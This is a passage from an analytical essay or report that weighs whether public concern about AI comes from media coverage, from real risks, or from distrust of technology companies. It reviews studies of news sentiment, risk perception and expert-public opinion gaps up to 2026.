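AI researchers have seen the Terminator films too, and presumably few would say that the films formed their own opinion of AI. Researchers who assume that the films formed everyone else's may be showing the third-person effect, the tendency to think that media influence other people more than oneself. Nanotechnologists went further and feared the influence of a film that nobody had seen.

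The assumption may matter less than how researchers act on it. If AI researchers avoid journalists, as Garvey and Maskal feared, reporters will have fewer experts to quote, and coverage might get worse even if the original stories frightened nobody.

People are sometimes right to think that others are easier to influence. Someone who trains neural networks can spot a silly headline that a reader without that background might believe. Davison wondered whether people overestimate the effect on others or underestimate the effect on themselves. In the second case, AI researchers could be right that films influence the public but wrong to think themselves immune.

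### Publicity is cheaper than changing the product

Companies also have a practical reason to prefer the media explanation. A company can respond to a misunderstanding with advertisements, whose timing and content it controls. If people understand the product and still object to it, the company may have to delay a release, pay for safeguards or accept regulation. Schmidt's complaint about poor marketing implies that the remedy is better marketing, which is cheaper than those changes.

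Marris and colleagues noticed the same preference in the GM dispute. Institutions treated public distrust as a communication problem, separate from their other decisions. The focus groups suggested that trust depends much more on conduct, such as whether an institution admits past errors and whether anyone is penalized for mismanagement.

Promoters of GM crops also often recalled that people had once resisted trains and cars and then got used to them, implying that critics of GM crops would do the same. Marris and colleagues objected that this comparison left out the changes governments and manufacturers had made to those technologies before the public accepted them, such as rules for drivers and carmakers. Some of the early fears had also come true, including that cars would kill pedestrians.

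Self-interest can shape beliefs this way without anyone being dishonest. An engineer who has spent five years on a system will find it easier to believe that a reporter described it wrongly than that it does harm. But self-interest can explain almost any opinion. If Serazio is right that alarming warnings also help to sell AI, executives can look self-interested whether they play the danger down or up.

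Researchers also have mixed interests, since public alarm may bring restrictions while public excitement brings grants. One health researcher in the study by Samuel and colleagues worried that scientists were calling their work AI to attract money. The researcher compared them to Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a scandal over Facebook data, which had used the label "because that looks good on the branding". People with that incentive have little reason to complain about hype, yet the interviewees did so at length.

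### What AI researchers have said

Nobody knows how many AI researchers blame the media for public concern. Garvey and Maskal did not count the people who hold this belief. Nieman Lab reported, without giving a number, that many computer scientists and technologists in private companies complain in private of relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". Some academics have argued for a version of the belief in print. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025), the Rutgers team that studied "AI phobia", wrote that alarmist language in the news contributes to negative views of AI. Apart from a broader University College London survey of AI researchers' attitudes, most of the other evidence comes from two small sets of interviews and a questionnaire.

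The health researchers are the most revealing because they raised the subject themselves. Samuel and colleagues had planned to ask 18 scientists about the ethics of using AI to study population health. Nine of the ten in Britain and four of the eight in Canada brought up exaggerated public portrayals of AI. Some thought the media oversold what AI would do for society, and some objected to stories about machines replacing doctors or telling people what to do.

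The scientists did not put all the blame on journalists. One was unimpressed by computer scientists who boasted that they would make other professions irrelevant. Another pointed to the publicity around AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a professional Go player, and thought news reports had presented a system with one narrow skill as the best AI in the world.

Part of what the interviewees said does fit Terminator Syndrome. Some, particularly in Britain, thought that negative news stories made health workers afraid of AI, and many in Britain wanted better communication to close the "knowledge gap". But they also worried that flattering stories led doctors to trust AI too much. Three doubted that explanation would help. One had tried to show doctors the uncertainty in an algorithm's results, but most did not want to see it.

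Samuel and colleagues then examined 90 British and Canadian newspaper articles about AI in health, published over about a year from July 2018. They classed 78 of them (86.7%) as positive, eight as balanced and four as negative, so frightening stories were much rarer than the interviewed scientists had suggested. Samuel and colleagues thought the scientists were probably thinking of news about AI in general, while the sample covered only health. That is a simpler explanation than the hostile media effect. An article could also count as positive even if it briefly mentioned harms, so a nervous reader could have found something to worry about in some of the 78.

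*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 academics, held in the summer of 2020, about the stories people tell about AI. The academics mentioned *The Terminator* more often than any other science fiction, and they thought such stories had a strong influence on the public. They also accused big technology companies of overselling AI for profit. One said the future would be "more like Google than like The Terminator".

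These academics included scholars of literature and education, so their answers can't be treated as the views of AI developers. Chubb and colleagues asked them which stories dominate public discussion but did not check their answers against published stories or polls. An expert who says in such an interview that films have misled the public is making the kind of guess about other people's thinking that Davison described.

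One scientist they interviewed was annoyed by talk of AI as a threat to jobs or humanity and called it "completely untrue, broadly", because no AI system could do anything like what most humans can do. That was a reasonable description of AI in 2020, but progress has since made it outdated, as it did Selman's doubts.

The questionnaire comes from a report on the future of AI research that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025. The society's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, led the project, which covered 17 topics (Smith, 2026, *AAAI presidential panel*). The roboticist Rodney Brooks chaired the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. Of those who answered its questions, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality, and 87% supported a community initiative to educate the public,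 including the press and venture capitalists.

Only 36% of the people who took the AAAI survey chose to answer this set of questions, and those tired of hype were probably the most eager to. The chapter acknowledges this bias. It also reports that 90% agreed that the mismatch is hindering AI research, but the question was "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?", so anyone who picked one of the listed ways counted as agreeing.

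The AAAI respondents favour the deficit model's remedy, education, but they complain about overblown claims, not negative coverage. The chapter even cites a study that found press discussion of AI consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. But the chapter also links hype to fear, because many people who hear inflated claims expect to lose their jobs soon. The usual complaint about killer robots leaves out this effect of enthusiastic coverage.

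### Why an appealing belief can still be true

The media could be to blame for public fear of AI even if every AI researcher who blames them does so out of self-interest or selective memory. Concluding that a belief is false because of how someone came to hold it is called the genetic fallacy. Vallone and colleagues avoided it and remarked that the media are presumably "sometimes guilty as charged".

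The mechanisms affect how reliable researchers' complaints are as evidence. If developers would call coverage hostile whether or not it was, we can learn little about the coverage from their complaints and have to examine the stories directly.

People who hold the risk explanation deserve the same scrutiny. Social scientists who study technology also accept some ideas without checking them, and the deficit model may be one. Nerlich (2017) had worked in the field since about 2001 and had more or less taken the model for granted before she asked what evidence it was originally based on. She knew of some recent studies in which scientists seemed to hold the views the model attributes to them, but wondered whether there were any from 40 years earlier. If there were none, the deficit model began as a folk theory about scientists.

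Social scientists also benefit if the risk explanation is right. A government will hire teachers and publicists if it thinks its citizens are ignorant, but if it thinks they have good reasons for concern, it will want experts who can find out what those reasons are. Marris and colleagues ended their report by recommending qualitative social research to policymakers, which is the kind they do. The recommendation may be sound, but it suits them as much as a recommendation for better marketing suits the AI industry.

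Journalists have an obvious motive to deny that they frighten readers for clicks. Those who have exposed harm done by AI would also like to think that the harm worries their readers, not the headline. Safety campaigners need public support to win restrictions on AI, and a poll showing widespread concern helps them more if the concern reflects good judgement than if it came from a film.

Campaigners can also have a low opinion of the public. Marris and colleagues found that groups opposed to GM crops saw the public in much the same way as the crops' promoters did. A campaigner who is sure that company publicity has made everyone else complacent may be showing the third-person effect as clearly as a developer who blames *The Terminator* for public fear of AI.

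## The case that the public is responding to real risks

According to the risk explanation, public concern is mainly a reasonable response to facts about how AI is used and to warnings from people who know the technology. On this view, people can have good reasons for concern without understanding how AI works. A woman who has never heard of a neural network may still know that her employer now sorts job applications with software, that nobody asked the staff about it and that the company will keep the savings. Those who hold this view can accept that the public gets many details wrong and that some fears are silly, but they deny that more cheerful news would remove most of the concern.

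### Garvey's map of the risks

In *AI Risk Mitigation through Democratic Governance*, Garvey (2017) divided the risks of AI by domain and asked who creates each one and who bears it. He thought the military risks from autonomous weapons, which the United States, China and Russia were developing, were serious even without "Terminator-like scenarios". For political risks, he pointed to the 2016 US presidential election, when news feeds isolated partisans from one another and campaigns aimed messages at the people easiest to manipulate. For economic risks, he cited estimates that automation threatened 47% of jobs in the United States and 9% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and took the gap as a sign of how little experts knew. His social risks included software that learns prejudice from human data, which had already turned up in criminal sentencing.

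Garvey's seven domains of risk, the last of which was "spiritual" risk, did not at first include a separate one for human extinction. He thought extinction had crowded out other subjects since Stephen Hawking's warnings in 2014. By the time he finished his dissertation in 2019, he had replaced spiritual risk with existential risk.

Garvey's map gives people many reasons to worry about AI besides killer robots, but it lists kinds of harm without measuring them. Garvey did not estimate how many voters the news feeds misled or how many defendants received longer sentences. The seven domains are also so broad that almost any complaint about AI will match one of them.

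His question about who gains has more force. Garvey wrote in the dissertation that "one person's risk is another's profit". A company that saves money with a biased hiring program has little reason to look for the bias. Applicants have good reason to look for it, so the company may learn something from their complaints that it would not otherwise find out. In his interview with Stanford HAI, he applied the same reasoning to companies that train AI on people's data without their consent. He preferred to say that the companies had made the decision with nobody in the room to defend the public's privacy. That description suggests a solution, which is to include someone who would defend it, whereas calling this an ethical problem does not.

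### Intelligent Trial and Error

Garvey took his method for involving the public from his adviser, Ned Woodhouse. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why dangerous civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite many dire warnings. They had assumed that regulators had handled these technologies badly and were surprised to find a fairly intelligent process.

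People usually learn to manage complicated things by trial and error. Morone and Woodhouse explained why this can be too dangerous with pesticides or nuclear power. A single mistake may harm millions of people and be impossible to undo. Evidence of harm can also arrive late, and for the pesticide DDT it took about 25 years to accumulate. With more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use, no one can watch every hazard closely. The better regulators therefore took precautions that kept mistakes small and revealed them early, such as assuming the worst about some hazards and testing for harm instead of waiting for it to appear.

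Garvey (2018), in *A Framework for Evaluating Barriers to the Democratization of Artificial Intelligence*, turned Woodhouse's approach, by then called Intelligent Trial and Error, into a scorecard of five strategies with four questions each. An assessor gives a technology one to five points per question, for a total between 20 (worst) and 100 (best).

| Strategy | Examples of what an assessor would ask |
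|---|---|
| Public deliberation | Did debate begin early, and does it cover a wide range of concerns? |
| Democratic decision-making | Do all the main groups with a stake have a voice? Do advocates or critics bear the burden of proof? |
| Prudence | Do developers take strict precautions from the start and expand gradually? |
| Learning from experience | How strict is testing before release, and does anyone have an incentive to correct errors? |
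| Appropriate expertise | What counteracts innovators' conflicts of interest? Do weaker groups get expert advice? |

Garvey reported early findings on AI but gave no score. He thought companies and armed forces made decisions from the top down and in secret, and that AI was developing too fast for other organisations to respond to its effects. He also doubted that industry groups could police their own members' conflicts of interest.

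Under this scheme, public concern is useful because complaints are one way developers discover their mistakes. Garvey also objected when Google, Microsoft and other companies used "democratizing" AI to mean giving away code. He wanted the public to have some control over which systems companies build and how they use them.

But the cases that Morone and Woodhouse studied don't show that the public judged the dangers accurately. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania exposed residents within fifty miles to an average radiation dose of less than 1% of what they receive from natural sources in a year. In the 1970s the first gene-splicing experiments raised fears of new epidemics, yet thousands of experiments caused no known health problems. People may have been too afraid, but the absence of a disaster can't by itself show that. Their fear may have led to the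 precautions that kept them safe. Morone and Woodhouse also considered the possibilities that people had been lucky or that some harms had yet to appear.

### Why lay people and experts judge risk differently

Engineers often define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. By that definition, a hazard that kills one person every day is as great a risk as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 365,000 people at once, because both cause 365 expected deaths a year. Many people would fear the second far more, even if they understood the calculation.

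The psychologist Paul Slovic's article *Perception of risk* (1987) is the standard account of how people judge risk. Slovic and his colleagues compared technical estimates of yearly deaths from 25 activities and technologies with people's ratings of the risk. Experts' ratings followed the death counts so closely that they seemed to treat "risk" as another word for annual deaths. Lay people's ratings followed them only moderately. Lay people also considered whether those in danger had chosen the risk and could control it, how much dread the risk inspired, and whether the harms and benefits fell on the same people.

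Lay people may judge a risk differently from experts for reasons other than ignorance. A skier and a villager who lives downstream from a factory might face the same chance of death, but the villager didn't choose the danger, and somebody else makes money from it. An accurate estimate of the danger would not answer either objection, so the deficit model does not fit her case.

This doesn't make every lay judgement sensible. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) accepts that some patterns in lay judgement conflict with formal reasoning, while others reflect legitimate concerns that technical assessments leave out. Consent and fairness seem to be legitimate concerns, but dread is more doubtful because it might come from a film. Someone who blames the media for public fear of AI could accept all of Slovic's findings and still argue that *The Terminator*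 causes the dread.

AI has several of the features that worry lay people. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes it as a typical example of a new hazard that seems hard to control. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues used Slovic's approach to compare 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 of 71 scenarios, which ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". The experts generally rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

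The experts also gave risk less weight, relative to benefit, in their overall verdicts than the public did. An expert and a lay person who agreed exactly about a system's risks and benefits might therefore still disagree about whether it was worth having. The two groups' ratings were similar for AI that makes medical diagnoses and for criminal uses of AI, but differed for AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions. These last two uses involve power over people who may not have consented to it, so the disagreement fits Slovic's account. The experts have also built careers on AI, so their verdicts are not a neutral standard.

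More knowledge doesn't reliably bring the public closer to the experts' views. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT considered AI riskier, and others in which familiarity with AI was associated with greater trust. The public and experts also largely agree on some questions. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that the two groups differed widely in their enthusiasm for AI, but both wanted more personal control over it and worried that regulation would be too weak.

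### Four tests of whether concern tracks risk

Public concern tracks risk if it would be different were the risk different. A man who would worry just as much about AI whatever it did is not tracking anything, even if AI does turn out to be dangerous. Researchers can look for tracking in four ways:

1. People name harms that exist.
2. Concern rises when harms or credible warnings rise.
3. People who are more exposed to a harm worry about it more.
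4. The strength of people's worry fits the size of the risk.

Examples of harm from AI are easy to find. In *Are the robots taking over?*, Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) believe that a lack of education about AI is one of the main causes of fear about it. Yet they list an Amazon hiring program that was biased against women, a tool for predicting reoffending that was biased against black defendants, and lawsuits over insurance claims and job screening, and they call it understandable that such cases have made people apprehensive. If people say they worry about discrimination rather than a robot uprising, that is some evidence that they are responding to real risks. It is weak evidence, though, because a person whose fear began with a film might still mention discrimination when a pollster asks for a reason.

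Checking whether concern rises with harms or credible warnings is harder. Warnings have to count because some risks, such as human extinction, must be judged before they happen. A warning deserves more weight if the speaker knows the subject, gives reasons and has something to lose by speaking, not merely because it is frightening.

Neri and Cozman, in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020), examined Twitter posts about AI from 2007 to 2018. They found that the posts mostly associated AI with existential risk, an image that became popular after late 2014, and traced it to experts' public statements rather than actual disasters. This is evidence against the idea that Twitter users were responding to harms, though they may have been responding to credible warnings. How credible the warnings were depends on whether Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, two of the best-known people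 to give them, count as experts. Twitter users are also not typical of the public, and the data end four years before ChatGPT's release.

Another weakness of timing as evidence is that harms and news stories tend to increase together. To separate their effects, researchers would need to find harms that received little coverage or bursts of coverage without a new harm.

Comparing people at the same moment avoids part of this problem. Translators and plumbers see much the same national news, so if translators are more afraid of losing work to AI, the news alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The comparison has to use exposure to a harm, not to AI in general, because someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every evening has more contact with AI than most people but perhaps less to fear from it. The exposed group might also be more anxious to begin with. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*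 notes that people who feel threatened by one kind of technological hazard tend to fear others.

Judging whether worry fits the size of the risk is hardest, because experts disagree about the largest risks. In estimates that Hilliard and colleagues cite, "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. The survey of AI researchers that Alexander cited produced much higher estimates, though its question was broader. The estimates Hilliard and colleagues cite are also at least two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

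Hilliard and colleagues conclude from their figures that the threat is low. But even the lowest estimate, 0.38%, is an enormous risk on the engineers' definition, because 0.38% of eight billion people is about 30 million. Someone who accepted that estimate could still reasonably ignore an event that has a more than 99% chance of never happening. Polls of how concerned people are can't show whether worry or indifference is the mistake.

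Experts may disagree about AI risk partly because they have read different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 63% of the AI experts surveyed were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek power or resources to achieve them. Experts who knew such concepts tended to see more risk. Reading about safety may have made them worry, or they may have read about it because they were already worried. Despite the widespread unfamiliarity, 77% of those surveyed agreed that catastrophic risks deserve to be taken seriously. The paper suggests that cartoonish versions of the danger, such as the Terminator, may help explain why more experts don't engage with the serious ones. If so, the films may have made some experts less concerned, whatever their effect on the public.

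### Distrust of the companies

Graduating students booed Eric Schmidt in 2026 when he praised the coming of AI in a speech to them. In June, the economist Paul Krugman opened *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* with that scene and attributed the hostility mostly to how technology companies behave. He put some of the blame on the companies' own predictions of mass unemployment, but his other reasons have little to do with messaging.

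People fear AI partly because they feel they have no choice about it. Some employers require staff to use AI, and Google has built it into its search engine without a simple way to turn it off. Data centres make the drawbacks visible, and in a poll that Krugman cites, 57% of Americans would oppose one in their neighbourhood while 14% would support it. People also expect the gains from AI to go to those who are already rich.

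Krugman denies that Americans always greet new technology with suspicion. In 2015, 71% told Pew that technology companies had a positive effect on the country and 17% said the effect was negative. By 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, that goodwill had gone. Krugman attributes the change to the harm done by social media and to companies making their products worse for users.

Other people have made similar complaints. Brauner and colleagues describe interviews in which both members of the public and AI experts raised concerns about profit-driven development and the danger of greater inequality. Garvey told Stanford HAI that the century's major problems are "problems of distribution, not production". Quinnipiac's September poll found a high level of distrust of AI companies' leaders, which is consistent with these complaints.

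On this view, public concern comes from what companies have done rather than from media coverage. This also differs from the risk explanation, because a person can distrust a company without thinking its technology is dangerous. A patient might accept a diagnostic program from a public hospital and refuse the same program from an advertising company. If distrust is the main cause, concern should fall when companies ask permission or share their profits, even if the software stays the same, and safer software or more favorable news coverage would not be enough to resolve it.

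This explanation overlaps with the risk explanation, because the lay people in Slovic's research treated unfairness and lack of control as part of risk. In that broad sense, much of what Krugman describes is a response to risk. The two explanations are still worth separating, because a safety engineer can repair a faulty program but can't change who owns it.

Krugman's evidence is weaker than the length of his list suggests. The data-centre poll shows that people don't want to live near a data centre, not that this makes them worry about AI in general. The fall in trust after 2015 came when newspapers were full of Cambridge Analytica and similar scandals, so someone who blames the media could reply that the coverage caused it.

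### How both explanations can be partly true

People learn about many of AI's real harms from the news, as they did about the ozone hole. An applicant rejected by a biased program gets the same letter as any other rejected applicant, and may not suspect the software until a journalist investigates it.

Kasperson and colleagues' theory of the social amplification of risk describes how the public comes to respond to an event. The process begins with an accident, a discovery or a report of harm. Scientists, government agencies, journalists, activists and friends then pass on information about it, each leaving out some things and stressing others. People interpret this information according to their values and what those around them think. Their response can lead to new laws, lost sales or other consequences, which become news in turn.

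Three Mile Island was the main example Kasperson and colleagues used. They thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident led to stricter rules, wider opposition to nuclear power and reduced operation of reactors worldwide. The theory also covers risks that attract too little attention. They named smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses.

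They proposed that the amount of coverage can increase concern even when the stories are accurate and balanced, because reassuring statements may not cancel out alarming ones. Public disputes between experts can have the same effect by suggesting that nobody understands the hazard. An event may also worry people because they take it as a sign of worse to come. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause more alarm than a deadly train crash because people understand trains better than reactors.

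Two of their examples of such signals closely fit the current argument about AI. When officials resign "in conscience", people may conclude that those in charge are hiding the danger. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic would then have an effect beyond that of anything he said. When regulators say that a contaminant poses very little risk compared with other things, people may conclude that the regulators don't care about the victims. If so, Jensen Huang's assurances about AI could backfire. Kasperson and colleagues offered these as possible interpretations and had not tested them.

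Concern can also grow without journalists. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), people passed information about a risk from one to the next, and the content gradually disappeared while the sense of danger grew. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes something similar in online posts about chatbots, where users point one another to discussions and add one feared consequence to another. But some posts gave concrete examples, such as AI-written crime stories that readers took for real local news.

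What people have heard about AI may shape their own experience of it. In *The guarded engagement loop*, Syharat, Zaghi and Motaref (2026) suggest that people who expect a chatbot to be risky tell it less and give up after one poor answer, and that the worse results they get seem to confirm their doubts. The idea has not yet been tested directly, but it complicates any attempt to treat personal experience and media coverage as rival causes of concern.

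### Does coverage report, enlarge or invent?

Once both sides accept that people learn of most harms through the news, they can still disagree about what coverage does to those harms:

- **It reports them** if people would be about as concerned had they learned the same facts directly.
- **It enlarges them** if there is a real harm or a credible warning, but the coverage makes people more concerned than the facts would.
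- **It invents them** if there is neither a harm nor a credible warning behind the story.

Coverage might also make a risk seem smaller than it is, as Kasperson and colleagues' examples of neglected hazards suggest. A reader who mostly sees stories about product launches could be less concerned about AI than someone who knew all the facts.

The argument that the public is responding to real risks depends on the media mostly reporting those risks accurately, while the usual argument for blaming the media depends on coverage mostly exaggerating or inventing them. Which argument is right may vary from one harm to another. The same newspaper could accurately describe a biased hiring program, exaggerate how many jobs AI has destroyed, and claim that a chatbot wants revenge.

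Invention is the easiest of these to check, since someone can look for the event or warning behind a story. Exaggeration is harder to check because one has to know how large the risk is. Kasperson and colleagues denied that there is a "true" risk to compare with a socially "distorted" one. Taken strictly, their view would prevent anyone from saying that journalists had exaggerated a danger, or that the public was responding to a real one. In practice, they relied on experts' assessments whenever they called a risk minor. Counts provide a reasonable standard for countable harms, such as wrongful arrests or lost jobs, even if they leave out consent and fairness. No such standard exists for human extinction, so critics who accuse the media of exaggerating that risk have to take a side in a disagreement among experts.

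## Is news coverage of AI negative?

Researchers can find out whether coverage of AI is negative without deciding how dangerous AI is. They collect news stories, rate each one and count the ratings. Results differ between studies, partly because "negative" can mean gloomy language, a critical angle or a stated danger, and partly because coverage has changed since the release of ChatGPT.

### Garvey and Maskal's study

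Garvey and Maskal's data ran from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, to 2018. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the *New York Times*, the Associated Press, Reuters and CNBC among the sources. Garvey and Maskal scored the coverage with Google Cloud's sentiment analysis tool, which rates the emotion in a text, and combined this with a qualitative analysis.

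Google's tool gives each text two numbers, a score and a magnitude. The score measures the overall emotion, from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The magnitude measures how much emotion of either kind the text contains, so longer texts tend to have a higher one. It starts at zero and has no upper limit. A dry report on chip exports and an article that quotes a delighted patient and a furious nurse could both score close to zero, but the second would have a higher magnitude.

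Garvey and Maskal concluded that the available evidence did not support the claim that news coverage of AI is negative. Later researchers, including Xian and colleagues, often cite them for the stronger finding that coverage was mostly positive. Even the weaker conclusion counts against the usual version of the argument that media coverage causes public fear of AI, because that version requires hostile coverage.

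Six decades of news contain little early evidence about how AI was covered. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched *New York Times* article abstracts from 1956 to 1986 and found only 40 that mentioned AI, the earliest from 1977. An average over all six decades therefore depends mostly on the later years, unless each year counts equally. Stories from news agencies such as the Associated Press and Reuters probably score near zero for sentiment whatever the subject, because the agencies sell to newspapers of every political leaning and write in a deliberately plain style.

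Sentiment analysis also can't test the complaint about Terminator stills, because software that analyzes only the text gives a story the same score with or without the picture. Coverage could therefore have looked frightening even if the wording was calm.

### Other evidence from before ChatGPT

Fast and Horvitz extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots from more than three million *New York Times* articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016. They paid three online workers to rate each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic and to mark any specific hopes and fears in it. Throughout the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one.

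The workers agreed only 70% of the time on whether a text was optimistic or pessimistic. The measure is therefore rough, but random mistakes would be more likely to shrink a gap between optimistic and pessimistic coverage than to create one. The bigger limitation is that the study covers only one newspaper.

Some fears grew even though coverage stayed optimistic overall. The share of AI articles that mentioned humans losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Worries about jobs also increased sharply, while hopes that AI would make work easier became less common. The figures on loss of control are uncertain because there were only 231 mentions in three decades, and Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if just one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about one in five of the marked paragraphs did not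 express it.

These results could explain why people who remembered a growing number of stories about runaway AI thought that coverage overall had turned negative. Those stories had become more common, but so had positive ones. AI coverage of every kind had increased steeply since 2009.

In a 2018 study at the Reuters Institute, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues looked at where British news stories about AI came from. They found that nearly 60% of the articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the individual sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These figures don't measure tone, and a reporter can write a scathing article about a product launch. But when a company's announcement prompts a story, the company usually supplies the first description of what the product does.

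Researchers in Canada similarly found that newspapers there treated AI more as business news than as science news, and that established media quoted very few critics. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues then reviewed 30 published studies of AI coverage and found that most reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Their review is the best evidence for this period because it doesn't depend on one newspaper or one scoring method. But most studies of AI coverage concern rich countries such as the United States, Britain and Germany.

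Health coverage was the most positive. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI* (Frost and Carter, 2020) examined 136 items published between April 2019 and March 2020. All but one mentioned benefits, and nine mentioned ethical, legal or social implications. Only six framed AI as runaway science, heading for a catastrophe that nobody can stop. Eighteen of the items were press releases, which would have made the results more positive, but not by enough to matter. The 90 newspaper articles on AI in health that Samuel and colleagues studied were also overwhelmingly positive. Frost and Carter thought that medical AI might get more favourable coverage than AI in general.

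The evidence from this period is mixed. Xian and colleagues cite a study that found an increasingly critical tone in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. They also describe an analysis of five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018. Journalists at those papers discussed benefits more often than risks but were more specific about the risks, which may make the risks easier to remember.

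### Coverage since ChatGPT

The first large study of news coverage of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, found little negativity. Xian and colleagues collected 24,827 English-language articles published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023. Their software rated 66% of the articles neutral and 28% positive, which leaves 6% negative. Articles about business and new products were the most positive, while those about regulation and security were neutral to negative.

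These figures are open to doubt because about an eighth of the sample, 3,076 items, came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. But even if all those items were positive, removing them would still leave more than twice as many positive articles as negative ones. The overall percentages also count an article in a small trade publication as heavily as one in *USA Today*, although national American outlets, which reach the most readers, were less positive than local and specialised ones.

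Coverage on technology websites was also more positive than negative on the whole. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (Jain and Ranganathan, 2025) analysed 22,230 articles published between 2006 and July 2024 on ten of these sites, including *TechCrunch*, *Wired* and *The Verge*. It found that positive and negative language had both increased since 2022, while neutral language had declined. The monthly results are erratic, however. In April 2024 the average article was 67% positive, and by July it was more than half negative. Journalists' views are unlikely to have changed that much in three months, so some of the swing probably comes from the method or from which stories were in the sample.

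Jain and Ranganathan used a version of the same software as Xian and colleagues. Its developers trained it on tweets, and even on tweets it is right only about 70% of the time. Any mistake it tends to make with news articles would affect both studies, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent results would be.

Studies of headlines have produced conflicting results. Ittefaq and colleagues compared headlines from 12 countries. According to a summary by Syharat and colleagues, most were neutral, but negative headlines outnumbered positive ones, and about 24% were negative in the richer countries. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* reports the opposite balance for 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, with 18.3% positive and 5.1% negative. The two samples differ in place and time, and headlines are hard for software to score because they contain only about a dozen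 words.

Headlines are still worth studying separately from articles. Many publishers charge for articles but show the headlines to everyone, so far more people may see an alarming headline than the calmer article below it. The preprint *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) cites research in which articles often contradicted or toned down their headlines. When that happens, scores for whole articles would miss much of the alarm.

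That preprint is an early version of the Rutgers work on "AI phobia" and covers 67,091 headlines from November 2020 to February 2024. In the published version, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!*, Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) report a "persistent presence" of negative and fearful language. In the preprint, they called the level of negativity "unreasonable". The published wording is more defensible because counting headlines can establish a persistent presence, whereas "unreasonable" requires a judgement about how much fear AI deserves. Neither phrase means that most headlines were frightening. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues argue that such headlines can influence people even if they are a small part of the total.

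The best evidence on whether American coverage has become more negative comes from a University of Vienna master's thesis, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026). Paluch gathered 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets and predicted, before analyzing them, that their tone would become more positive. It became more negative, but by only 0.031 standard deviations a year. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical article lies from the average, so the tone shifted by about a fifth of that distance over seven years, too little for an ordinary reader to notice.

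Paluch searched for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so the sample leaves out stories that mention only ChatGPT or chatbots. Such stories became common after 2022 and may have been more negative or more positive than the rest. Other work on this period suggests that serious newspapers were becoming more sceptical. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, which found their coverage more critical than earlier researchers had assumed. European science journalists were less critical, at least in a small sample described in *Quality of science journalism in the age of Artificial Intelligence*, where 34 of 40 articles were mainly positive or neutral.

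The newest figures show a much larger change. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports that between 2025 and the first half of 2026, the positive share of coverage fell from 57% to 47%, while the negative share rose from 13% to 28%. The figures come from CARMA, a company that measures press coverage for communications departments. Its 2026 sample consists of 6,006 articles from 500 major outlets in 45 countries and territories. The 2025 sample covered only 37 countries and territories, according to *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* (Middle East AI News). The added markets may explain some of the change, but they are unlikely to explain all of it because the change is so large.

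| Study | Period | Text rated | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xian and colleagues | January 2018–November 2023 | Articles on generative AI | 28% | 6% |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | August 2024–July 2025 | Headlines | 18.3% | 5.1% |
| Sanchis | 2025 | Articles | 57% | 13% |
| Sanchis | January–June 2026 | Articles | 47% | 28% |

The table's rows come from different scoring methods, and only the last two can show a trend. The jump from 18.3% to 57% positive doesn't mean that coverage suddenly improved in 2025, since CARMA puts far fewer articles in the middle than the other researchers' software does.

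Sanchis attributes the darker coverage in 2026 to a wide range of subjects, including lawsuits, fake images, cybercrime, job losses and the use of AI in war. Killer robots were not the main reason. Autonomous weapons accounted for only 6% of the coverage of AI in defence, and most of the rest concerned subjects such as competition between countries, intelligence and relations between governments and AI companies.

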